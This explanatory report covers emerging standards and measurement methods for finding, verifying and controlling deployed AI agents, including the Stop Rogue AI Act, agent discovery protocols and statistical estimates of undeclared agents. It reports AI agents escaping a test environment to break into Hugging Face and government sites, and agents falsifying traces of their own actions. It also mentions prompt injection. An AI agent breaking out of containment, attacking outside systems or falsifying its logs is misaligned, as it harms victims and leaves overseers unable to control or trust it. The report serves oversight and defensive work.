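# Standards and measurement methods for finding, verifying and controlling deployed AI agents

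## What operators are being asked to do, and what a standard is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan or decide and then acts on other systems on behalf of a person or organisation. Companies and governments now run agents inside their own networks, where the agents read mail, change records, write code and spend money. An operator is an organisation that runs an agent or whose systems an agent acts on, and it has to keep the agent within limits. The technical standards for doing this are new, and standards bodies are still writing many of them. For some of the tasks, there is no agreed way to measure whether an operator has done them.

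An agent acts on other systems, and an AI model determines which steps it takes, so its operator cannot learn from the code alone what it will do next. Chatbots and fixed scripts, two older kinds of software, each share only part of this description. A chatbot also uses an AI model, but it produces text for a person to read, and the person takes any action that follows. A fixed script also acts on other systems, but its programmer chose every step in advance, so the same input leads to the same action.

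A hypothetical company runs 10,000 software workloads, which are programs or services on its own machines or in its rented cloud, such as databases, web servers and nightly back-up jobs. One of them is an agent that buys supplies. A script in its place would order 500 boxes of gloves whenever stock fell below 200, and a chatbot would tell a clerk which supplier is cheapest. The agent reads the stock figures, compares suppliers' offers, chooses a different box size from a new supplier and places the order with the company's money, in a sequence that nobody wrote down beforehand.

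The line between agents and other software is unclear in practice. A chatbot on the company's website becomes an agent once it can issue refunds. A script that passes each invoice to a model and pays the ones the model approves is an agent under the definition above, whatever its programmer calls it. A buying agent that needs a clerk's approval for large orders is still an agent, because it places small orders on its own. Two auditors who draw the line in different places will, without either making a mistake, report different numbers of agents among the same 10,000 workloads.

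### Find, verify, control: the Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains the most explicit list of what operators should be able to do. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to develop standards, guidelines and best practices for discovering, verifying and controlling AI agents.

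*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, divides the work into four parts. An organisation would find and track every agent on its systems in a continuous, readable inventory. It would verify who built and who operates each agent, using identity and provenance information that it can check itself rather than relying on a vendor's word. It would monitor agents in real time for data theft, behaviour outside their approved limits and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. It would also be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that the standards should cover how to evaluate the security and reliability of agents and how to produce tamper-proof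 logs of their actions.

For the invented company, taking inventory is harder than it sounds because the list has to include both the buying agent, which everyone in purchasing knows about, and the agent that someone in marketing switched on last week without telling anyone. To verify the buying agent, the company must be able to establish which vendor built it and which person or department answers for its orders. To control it, the company needs a spending limit and a way to cut the agent off at any hour. Logs and tests support all three tasks. The company needs logs to show that an order to stop took effect, and tests to learn how the agent handles a fraudulent offer before a real one arrives.

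Sabin reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. A private hospital that sells nothing to the federal government, for example, could ignore them. The bill would use government purchasing to push federal agencies and their contractors to meet the standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would work to get federal civilian agencies to apply them in their security programmes.

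The office of Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, contends that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can reach, because employees switch agents on, software suppliers embed them in their products and vendors deploy them. In remarks that appear in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer compares agents to cars, which nobody may drive without a licence plate and insurance, and promises that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Lawler, also a sponsor, presents the bill as the alternative to a pause in AI development, arguing that a pause does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network.

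The comparison with cars overstates what the bill would do. States issue number plates and can fine drivers who don't have them, whereas the bill would have NIST publish documents that most organisations would be free to ignore. The comparison also confuses identifying who is responsible for a vehicle, as a plate does, with certifying that a driver has passed a test, as a licence does. An agent with a verified identity may still behave badly. The comparison is weakest for the agents that most worry the sponsors, which are undeclared agents that nobody has registered with the operator. A registration scheme helps the operator find these only if the operator also has an independent way to detect traffic from unregistered agents.

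Lawler's argument is stronger, at least within its scope. Operators would still need an inventory of the agents already deployed if every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow. But an inventory and a halt to training address different concerns, and an operator could want both.

Gottheimer's office names five supporters of the bill: Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy, Infoblox, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The first three sell related products: Palo Alto Networks sells network security, GoDaddy registers internet domain names, and Infoblox sells software for managing the domain name system, the directory that turns names into network addresses. Infoblox's chief legal officer, Wei Chen, praises the bill for promoting open discovery standards built on existing infrastructure such as the domain name system. This could well be good engineering, and the standards she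 describes would be open to rival vendors, but it is also her company's line of business. The five include no hospital, utility or bank, so the list is little evidence of whether the organisations that would have to do the work want it.

The events behind the bill took place within a few weeks. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that they were its own (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR, published an independent review on 26 August. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*,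 they found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified traces of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, though on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records further disclosures that month by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites, including a Medicare portal. In a letter of 15 September, ten members of the House also cited disclosures from Meta.

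Some of these disclosures strengthened the case for the bill but cannot have prompted it, because they came after its sponsors had announced it. It is unclear how much the bill's remedies would have helped Hugging Face. The company announced an intrusion five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility for it. Verifiable identity for agents should shorten that kind of delay, but an agent that breaks in is unlikely to present a valid credential. The remedies fit OpenAI's side of the incident better. OpenAI knew it was running the agents and had built the environment meant to contain them, but its controls failed. The falsified traces show why an operator also needs records that an agent cannot alter.

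### The June amendment, and where the bill stands

The bill's forerunner, an amendment of June 2026, put the Defense Department in the lead and set a deadline of 180 days. The September bill puts NIST in the lead and, according to Sabin, gives it one year from enactment. The change of lead matters more than the extra six months. The Defense Department can order its own units to comply and can write requirements into its contracts, but a civilian company with no defence business has little reason to read them. NIST has almost no power to compel anyone, but it has long experience of writing drafts with industry and putting them out for public comment, and companies use its security guidance even when they don't have to.

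The Stop Rogue AI Act's date of introduction is unclear. Sabin's article, published on the morning of Thursday 3 September, said the bill would be introduced that day. Gottheimer's release gives Wednesday 9 September, and Lawler's release, as listed by Targeted News Service, is dated 15 September. Neither Sabin nor Gottheimer's office gives a bill number or names a committee. The September dates may mark announcements rather than formal introductions. Gottheimer announced two other bills on 18 September that were not formally introduced until 1 October and 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The best-supported date is 9 September because it comes from the lead sponsor, but the congressional record could still show a later one.

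Palo Alto Networks calls the bill the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act" in its statement of support, which may help anyone searching for the text. Without that text, this account relies on the sponsors' summary and Sabin's reporting, and the legal wording could be narrower or broader than either.

The bill lapses when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In September, the privacy professionals' association IAPP thought the chance of any AI safety law before the November election might be remote (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*), and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the election, and that a new cross-party AI caucus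 in the House plans to help write and advance AI bills. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, but it would have to start over.

Rival proposals mostly target the companies that make models and agents. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet agent vendors. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it judges too dangerous. On 10 November, Gottheimer and Lawler also introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. Gottheimer therefore wants compulsory review for models but mostly voluntary standards for the organisations that use agents. The combination is defensible because a handful of developers build the most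 powerful models, while operators number in the many thousands and differ in almost every respect. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments even for developers. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not change what operators are asked to do.

### Five kinds of document

The bill calls for "standards, guidelines, and best practices," and people often refer to all of these as standards. What an operator can do with a document depends on which kind it is. The table describes five kinds, each with an invented provision about stopping the buying agent.

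| Kind | What it contains | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Requirements or characteristics for repeated use, which a recognised body has approved by consensus | Voluntary, until a law or contract demands it | The operator shall be able to withdraw any agent's access within a stated time |
| Guideline | Advice, with room for judgement | None of its own | The operator should rehearse stopping its agents twice a year |
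| Protocol specification | The messages that two systems exchange, their format and their order | Whoever wants to connect has to follow it | The message that tells a supplier's system that the agent's credential is no longer valid |
| Test method | What to measure, how, under what conditions and with what uncertainty | None of its own; other documents refer to it | Withdraw the credential under normal load, time the last order that still goes through, repeat, report the spread |
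| Regulation | Obligations that a public authority imposes | Legal, with penalties | A company that cannot stop an agent within the stated time pays a fine |

The kinds overlap, because "standard" describes the status of a document as well as its content. A protocol specification or a test method also becomes a standard when a standards body adopts it. A regulation or a purchaser's contract can incorporate a standard by citing it, and the Stop Rogue AI Act uses contracts in this way for federal contractors.

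It is easy to mistake one kind of standard for another, and doing so causes problems. Suppose the invented company adopts a protocol for agent credentials. Its buying agent can now prove its identity to suppliers' systems, but the company still does not know how many other agents it has, because a specification describes how connected systems communicate and does not cover systems that never connect. A requirement is also not enough by itself. A requirement to stop an agent "within a stated time" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies when the clock starts and what counts as stopped. One laboratory may stop timing when the company cancels the agent's credential and another when the last supplier refuses an order, so the two could certify very different products under the same requirement.

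### Who writes which

NIST mainly writes guidelines, catalogues of security controls and test methods, and is not a regulator. A small set of its publications, the Federal Information Processing Standards, binds federal agencies. Private companies follow most of its security guidance only because they choose to or because a customer requires it. Since 1996, federal law has required US agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own, so NIST does much of its work in other organisations' committees.

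The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) produces protocol specifications for the internet. Engineers take part as individuals, debate on open mailing lists and publish the results free of charge. Their work includes OAuth, a framework that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account at another. This makes OAuth an obvious starting point for agents that act for people. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit membership body, builds on OAuth with specifications for logging in and for reporting that an account or session is no longer safe.

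The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) develop standards through national delegations, which vote on drafts. Their joint subcommittee on AI produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers the company's processes and is not evidence of how any particular agent behaves.

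In Europe, the same kind of committee work can have legal effect. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, write standards for the EU's AI Act at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it meets those requirements.

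Industry groups move fastest. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google followed in April 2025 with a protocol for messages between agents. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software projects. Developers were using such protocols well before any formal body could have completed a ballot. The drawback of this speed is that the first version reflects what its makers needed, usually a way to connect systems, and identity and revocation are addressed later.

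### NIST's initiative and the new vocabulary

In February 2026, NIST's AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative without waiting for Congress to act. The first strand supports industry-led standards and US participation in international standards bodies, the second supports community-maintained open-source protocols, and the third is research on agent security and identity. Alongside that research, NIST runs a practical project on agent identity. The first two strands concern documents that let agents work together and let companies claim conformity. Test methods depend mostly on the third, because someone must show that a measurement works before anyone can standardise it.

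The initiative overlaps with much of what the Stop Rogue AI Act would order. The bill would add a deadline, a required list of subjects and the leverage of federal purchasing. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June on a separate draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would give CAISI a basis in statute.

Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has become CAISSI. Documents from before the order keep the old terms, so an operator searching for federal guidance on agents needs both sets. The new term also appears in the name of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,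 2026), the task force is to assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. In the research literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human being, but the agencies use the term for AI in general, including the software that orders the gloves.

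## Finding every agent and measuring what was missed

"Discovery" has two meanings in work on AI agents. For operators, it means finding, listing and tracking the agents that run in their systems or seek access to them, including undeclared ones. For engineers who write protocols, it means the way one agent looks up another. The inventory in the Stop Rogue AI Act involves the first kind of discovery, but most of the new technical specifications address the second and do little to reveal undeclared agents.

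### Searching the operator's own systems

Most inventories start with registration, in which someone records an agent's owner, its purpose, what it may reach and when it should stop before it goes live. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that long-lived ones be reviewed periodically. A register holds facts that no scan can recover, above all why an agent exists and who answers for it. But it misses every agent whose owner never registered it, and Help Net Security warns that people often create agents outside the normal process for issuing identities. If the invented company had 150 agents and spent half an hour reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews would take 300 staff hours a year. A slow approval process also gives employees a reason to avoid registering their agents.

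Identity and credential records depend less on anyone's cooperation. An agent that acts on a company's systems normally needs a credential, so the operator can check its service accounts, access tokens and the permissions employees have granted to outside applications. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga calls this the layer through which a deployed agent acts, and criticises recent federal guidance because the monitoring it describes omits this layer. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, but the customer still has the logs of its own identity provider and cloud accounts.

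These records rarely show whether a model or a fixed script is using a token, and an agent that works through an employee's login looks like the employee. The records are also typically kept for only 90 days, according to the Mitiga co-founder, who reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there. With that retention period, a victim that began searching on the day of such a notice would have six days before the first evidence disappeared. Most companies already collect these logs, so the main expenses are storing them longer and working out what each token is for.

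Network logs help because most agents have to contact a model that runs on someone else's computers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An operator can therefore detect much of this traffic by watching for connections to a short list of internet addresses. But a connection shows only that some program used a model. A clerk who asks a chatbot about glove prices and an agent that orders the gloves may contact the same address. The operator will also miss agents whose vendor calls the model from its own servers, agents that use a model stored on the same machine, and anything on an employee's private phone. Logging destinations is cheap for a company that already routes its traffic through a central point. Decrypting the traffic to see what the program asked for requires much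 more spending on equipment and intrudes much further on employees' privacy.

To find an agent on a laptop, the operator usually has to inspect the laptop itself. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains why, using the example of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server gives an agent access to tools such as a database or a command line. A remote MCP server is a web service that other machines can contact. A local one starts on the user's machine as part of the agent's application, has the same file access as the user and accepts no connections from outside. A network scan cannot detect a local server, but software on the laptop can list running programs, installed packages and configuration files. Such software needs deep access to every machine and constant updating, and the company cannot install it on machines it doesn't manage. It also misses agents that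 a supplier adds to a product the company already uses, because no new program appears. To find those agents, the operator depends on release notes, contract terms and asking the supplier.

Remote servers are also hard to count. Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and internet-scanning services, then sent each one the protocol's opening message and checked whether it answered correctly. The last of four runs in July 2026 began with about 4,110 candidates and confirmed 296. Over all four runs, Padilla confirmed 640 servers, whereas Censys, a company that scans the internet, had estimated more than 21,000 in May. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 no longer answered three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, although some of the servers may only have been slow or blocking the scanner. Padilla counted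 tool servers rather than agents, but if agents come and go at a similar rate, a quarterly inventory will quickly go out of date.

Websites also receive visits from agents that their operators don't run. A site can compare a visiting program's network address and User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software, with lists that developers publish. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index have stable, published strings and address ranges. Another 6 use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from residential or local addresses, so they resemble human visitors. Anyone can also send a false string. Sites can look for other traces of automation, such as typing rhythm or unusual browser settings, and *FP-Agent* (2026) studies this kind of fingerprinting for AI browsing agents. These checks take a lot of work to maintain because developers can remove a trace once they learn of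 it, and a site may turn away a paying customer because of a false match.

### How agents look each other up

Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol that Google published for messages between agents, uses a file called an agent card, which the agent's provider puts at a fixed location on its own website. The card states the agent's name, provider and skills, how to log in, and which interfaces the agent offers, in order of preference. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how a second agent fetches the card, reads the skills to decide whether the first agent suits the job, and takes the first interface on the list that it can also use. For example, a glove supplier could publish a card that advertises price quotations, and a customer's buying agent could then request a quotation without the two firms' engineers arranging anything beforehand.

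The A2A specification is finished, but few companies use it. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers (about 0.3%) served a card. Fifteen of the 65 still used a location that the specification abandoned in July 2025 and that current clients do not check.

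Lane also reports that only 10 of the cards pass every structural check and that 41 break a hard requirement. These figures are less reliable than the count of 65, which doesn't depend on the checks. Lane treats it as an error when a card contains a field called "supportedInterfaces" instead of "additionalInterfaces", or when it lacks its own web address. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 introduced "supportedInterfaces" and removed the separate address. Some of the 41 cards may therefore follow the current version correctly, while the checks follow the previous one. The count of 65 does not show how many of the companies run agents, because the probe cannot detect an agent without a card.

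A registry collects cards in one place so that clients can search them by skill or provider. A company can keep one for its own staff and also use it as the register of approved agents, which is where the two meanings of discovery are closest. However, there is no standard way to query a registry, so a client written for one may not work with another. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* left a standard query method for future work in 2025, and Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a copy of the documentation from March 2026, still doesn't specify one. The remaining option in the documentation is to give the client the other agent's details directly, which works between firms that already know each other.

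Two proposals would use the domain name system (DNS) instead. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* describes them as complementary. Under DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), which Infoblox is advancing, a company publishes its agents' connection details in ordinary DNS records. A client that knows the company's domain can look up where those agents are. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant to check whether the agent at that location is the right one.

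*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at GoDaddy, describes a procedure for registering agents. A company chooses a name that combines a version number with a domain, for example to identify version 1.0.0 of the agent at buying.example.com. A registration authority checks that the company controls the domain by having it place a given value in its DNS records or on its website. The authority then obtains a certificate for that version, separate from the website's ordinary certificate, and enters the registration in a tamper-evident log. Independent search services read the log and build directories from it. Before a transaction, a client checks the agent's certificates, and if the transaction is riskier, it can also check that the log contains the registration.

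Neither proposal is a standard. The ANS document, which replaced an earlier draft of the same name, is an independent submission, meaning one not adopted by an IETF working group. Its April 2026 version carried an expiry date of 15 October. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, so press descriptions of an "IETF draft" imply more approval than the documents have. According to kenhuangus, in *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*, GoDaddy nevertheless opened an early version of its own service in November 2025. *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation* reports that the company has promised to hand over the specification.

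The main argument for DNS is that it already exists and works at internet scale. Every organisation with a website has a domain. *Infoblox & GoDaddy back open standards for AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the two companies want to avoid a proprietary registry or a system that a few vendors control. According to slides by GoDaddy (2026), bodies that already govern names and certificates would also oversee ANS. A domain also stays the same when a company changes its software, so trading partners can build a history with the agent behind it.

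The main objection is that control of a domain does not establish who someone is. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent, when an attacker has registered a similar domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. Because the certificate is genuine, the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier. A company can narrow this gap by adding a legal entity identifier to its ANS registration, but the basic registration does not require one. Each software change also needs a new registration, which Courtney and colleagues hope to reduce to a single command. The log proves only which version the company declared, which may not be the version that is running. Companies may also not want outsiders to read a list of their agents in public DNS records.

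The two main sponsors of these proposals, GoDaddy and Infoblox, sell name services and support the Stop Rogue AI Act. GoDaddy could sell more domains and certificates, although a company can create names under a domain it already owns. Infoblox's praise for the bill may overstate how much it favours DNS, which the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer does not mention in its list of duties. The engineering case should be judged separately from these endorsements, and it is much stronger for agents that trade with other companies than for an inventory of a company's own agents.

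### Signed web requests

An agent that visits a website may claim to come from a well-known company, and the site needs a way to check. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is writing a protocol for this, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it would work. The agent's provider creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. When the agent requests a page, it includes a signature made with the private key, a statement of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The site fetches the public key or uses a copy saved from an earlier visit, checks the signature and applies its own rule for that address.

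A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. In its simplest form, the signature covers the name of the website but not the page, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. There is no revocation mechanism, so if a thief obtains the private key, the provider can only remove the matching public key and wait for each site to refresh its copy.

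The working group has adopted Meunier and Major's draft, but it is not yet a standard, and the version of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027. Both men's employers have an interest in the result. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which sells services that filter automated traffic, and Major works at Google, which runs a great deal of it. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the index that signed its requests.

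The protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", in the draft's words. A site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. A provider whose address gets a bad reputation can also switch to a new one. Agent cards, registries and ANS names have the same limit, because they also depend on the agent's provider choosing to take part. An operator can require participation inside its own network, for example by refusing credentials to unregistered agents, but it would still miss an agent that uses an employee's login. On the public web, it cannot refuse every unsigned request without also refusing its human visitors.

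### What counts as one agent

An operator cannot measure how many agents it has missed until it has decided what counts as one agent. Suppose the invented company runs a copy of its buying agent in each of four offices, and each copy starts five short-lived helpers to compare suppliers' offers. An inventory of products lists one agent, an inventory of credentials lists four if each copy has its own, and a list of running programs shows 24. The schemes for declared agents also count differently. Under ANS, an agent updated monthly gets twelve names in a year, while a site that uses Web Bot Auth treats everything signed with the keys at one address as a single client. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident counted roughly 1,200 agents, but an inventory of products could have listed them all as one.

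The index shows that different criteria can produce very different counts of agents, all of which can be correct. A public website that Staufer and colleagues consulted lists more than 600 "agentic" systems and products. Their own search produced 95 candidates, of which 30 met their conditions. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, complete at least three steps with tools by itself, be able to change things on a computer and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available and either popular or made by a prominent developer. Where a company sold both a ready-made agent and a kit for building similar ones, the researchers counted them as one.

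A credential is probably the best unit to count in an inventory meant to control agents, because the operator can withdraw it. The register can also list the product and responsible person for each credential. Counting credentials undercounts agents when several share a token, which is a good reason to forbid sharing. The results of two searches are comparable only if both use the same counting rule.

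### Testing a search with planted agents

The most direct way to test a search is to hide some agents and see whether it finds them. Someone outside the search team deploys 20 harmless agents across the company without telling the team. If the team finds 18, its detection rate in the test is 90%. With so few agents, luck has a large influence. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true detection rates compatible with the result, runs from about 68% to 99%. Even finding all 20 would leave a lower limit of about 83%. Finding 90 out of 100 gives the same 90% rate with a narrower interval, about 82% to 95%.

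The interval allows for luck but not for a poor choice of planted agents. Suppose 18 of the 20 planted agents used company service accounts, the other two ran on laptops with personal accounts, and the team missed only those two. The team would score 90% overall but zero on the kind of agent that people are most likely to leave undeclared. Whoever plants the agents therefore has to include enough of every kind that matters and report the result for each kind. A test method would also have to specify how long the team may search and how the planted agents behave, since an idle agent produces no traffic to find. The test takes staff time, and each planted agent needs an expiry date in case someone forgets to remove it.

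### Estimating the total from two searches

A second approach, capture-recapture, needs no planted agents. Biologists developed it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch another batch and see how many are marked. An operator can do the same with two independent searches, such as one through credential records and one through machine scans.

Suppose the first search finds 120 agents, the second finds 90, and 60 agents appear in both. The first search has found 60 of the second search's 90, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all agents, its 120 imply a total of 180. The general formula is

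$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{60} = 180$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by the two searches and $m$ is the number found by both. The company now knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 are still missing. A standard correction for small samples, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out with its variance, gives almost the same total and a 95% interval of about 161 to 198.

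*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in Gaza, discusses two of the assumptions behind this estimate. The population must not change between the searches, and being on one list must not affect an individual's chance of being on the other. The second is harder to satisfy for agents. If 70 further agents run on private phones that neither search can reach, the true total is 250, but the estimate remains 180 because the three numbers in the formula stay the same.

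The error arises even when no agent is completely hidden. Suppose a company has 200 agents, half of them easy to find and half difficult, and each of two searches finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the difficult ones. Each search then finds 110 agents, and on average 85 appear in both. The formula gives a total of 142. Together the searches find 135 agents, so the company would conclude that it had found 95% of them, when it had found about two-thirds. The easy agents inflate the overlap, which makes the searches look more thorough than they were.

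Padilla's figures allow a rough check of the formula. The last two runs confirmed 464 and 296 servers, with 271 in both, which gives an estimated total of about 507. That is fewer than the 640 servers Padilla confirmed over the month and a small fraction of the Censys estimate. Part of the gap comes from servers that appeared and vanished between runs, and Censys counted differently. But both runs also used the same eleven sources, so both missed any server that none of those sources listed. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) has a similar weakness because it relied on two scanning services that may both miss machines behind firewalls or on private networks.

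Researchers estimating the size of the web faced this problem decades ago. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), Lawrence and Giles compared the results of six search engines in 1998 and recognised that their estimate was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis accounted for some pages being harder to find, and its estimate was about 2.5 times as large.

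Matching errors can also make the estimate too high. If ten of the 60 shared agents appear under different names on the two lists, the apparent overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. Agents that disappear between the searches have a similar effect. An operator should therefore run both searches within the same few days, match the records carefully and choose search methods that miss agents for different reasons. If the matching is sound, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

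The overlap also helps check whether the planted agents are as hard to find as real ones. In the worked example, the first search found two-thirds of the agents the second found. If it had found 90% of the planted agents, they would probably have been easier to find than the real ones, though 20 are too few to be certain.

### When most alerts are false

Both tests measure how many agents a search misses. A search can also flag software that isn't an agent, and these false alarms determine how much work the search creates. Suppose the invented company has 180 agents among its 10,000 workloads. It buys a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other workloads.

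| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Other workloads | 196 | 9,624 | 9,820 |
| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

Only 171 of the 367 alerts, or 47%, point to an agent. The detector is accurate for each workload it examines, but other software outnumbers agents by more than 50 to 1, so a 2% false-alarm rate produces 196 false alerts, more than the 171 correct ones from detecting 95% of the agents. To make nine alerts in ten correct, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%. If the company had 1,800 agents instead of 180, the original detector would reach that level without any changes. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what share of the workloads in the vendor's test were agents.

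The company could pass the 367 flagged workloads through a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, about 98% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the company would miss nine more agents. In practice, both detectors are likely to be wrong about the same workloads. For example, a fixed script that sends text to a model for translation may well trigger both, because it contacts a model provider and holds an access token.

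### What is known about unlisted agents

There appears to be no independent measurement of how many agents organisations fail to list. Gottheimer claims that most organisations cannot tell how many unauthorised agents they have, but gives no figure. The available figures mostly concern other questions or come from sellers. According to the title of a DataDome post cited in *FP-Agent*, 80% of agents don't properly identify themselves. That figure concerns agents that visit websites, and DataDome benefits from a high number because it sells bot detection. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The survey measures reported adoption, and respondents cannot report agents that nobody in their company knows about.

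Independent data on what developers disclose is better. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents and found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were largest in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default, to users or others it deals with, that it is an AI. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies provided substantive comments.

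These figures describe public documents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers did not test how the agents behave, so an agent might identify itself even if that behavior is not publicly documented. The index also excludes products that companies build for internal use, which are among the agents an operator most needs to find for itself.

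## Verifying who an agent is and who answers for it

An operator that has found an agent still has to establish whose it is. Suppose a glove supplier receives an order for 500 boxes from software identified as a company's buying agent. Before shipping, the supplier needs to know whether the agent really belongs to that company and whether anyone there authorised the order. The company also needs to check facts about its own agent, such as who built it and whether the server still runs the version the company approved.

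| Question | Main evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the agent it claims to be? | A signed credential for the software | The company's credential service |
| Who authorised it? | A token that names the person and the agent | The company's authorisation server |
| Who built it, and who runs it? | A signed provenance record, plus the operator's register | The vendor and the operator |
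| What software is running? | Hardware attestation | The maker of the chip |

*NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) also treats agent identity as a set of separate problems. Each row of the table needs its own evidence, and a company can easily have evidence for the first two rows but for neither of the others.

### Giving the agent its own credential

Many agents have no credential of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, reports that people commonly share their own logins with agents or give them an API key, a secret string that a program sends when it calls a service. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so it doesn't identify the caller. People also leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

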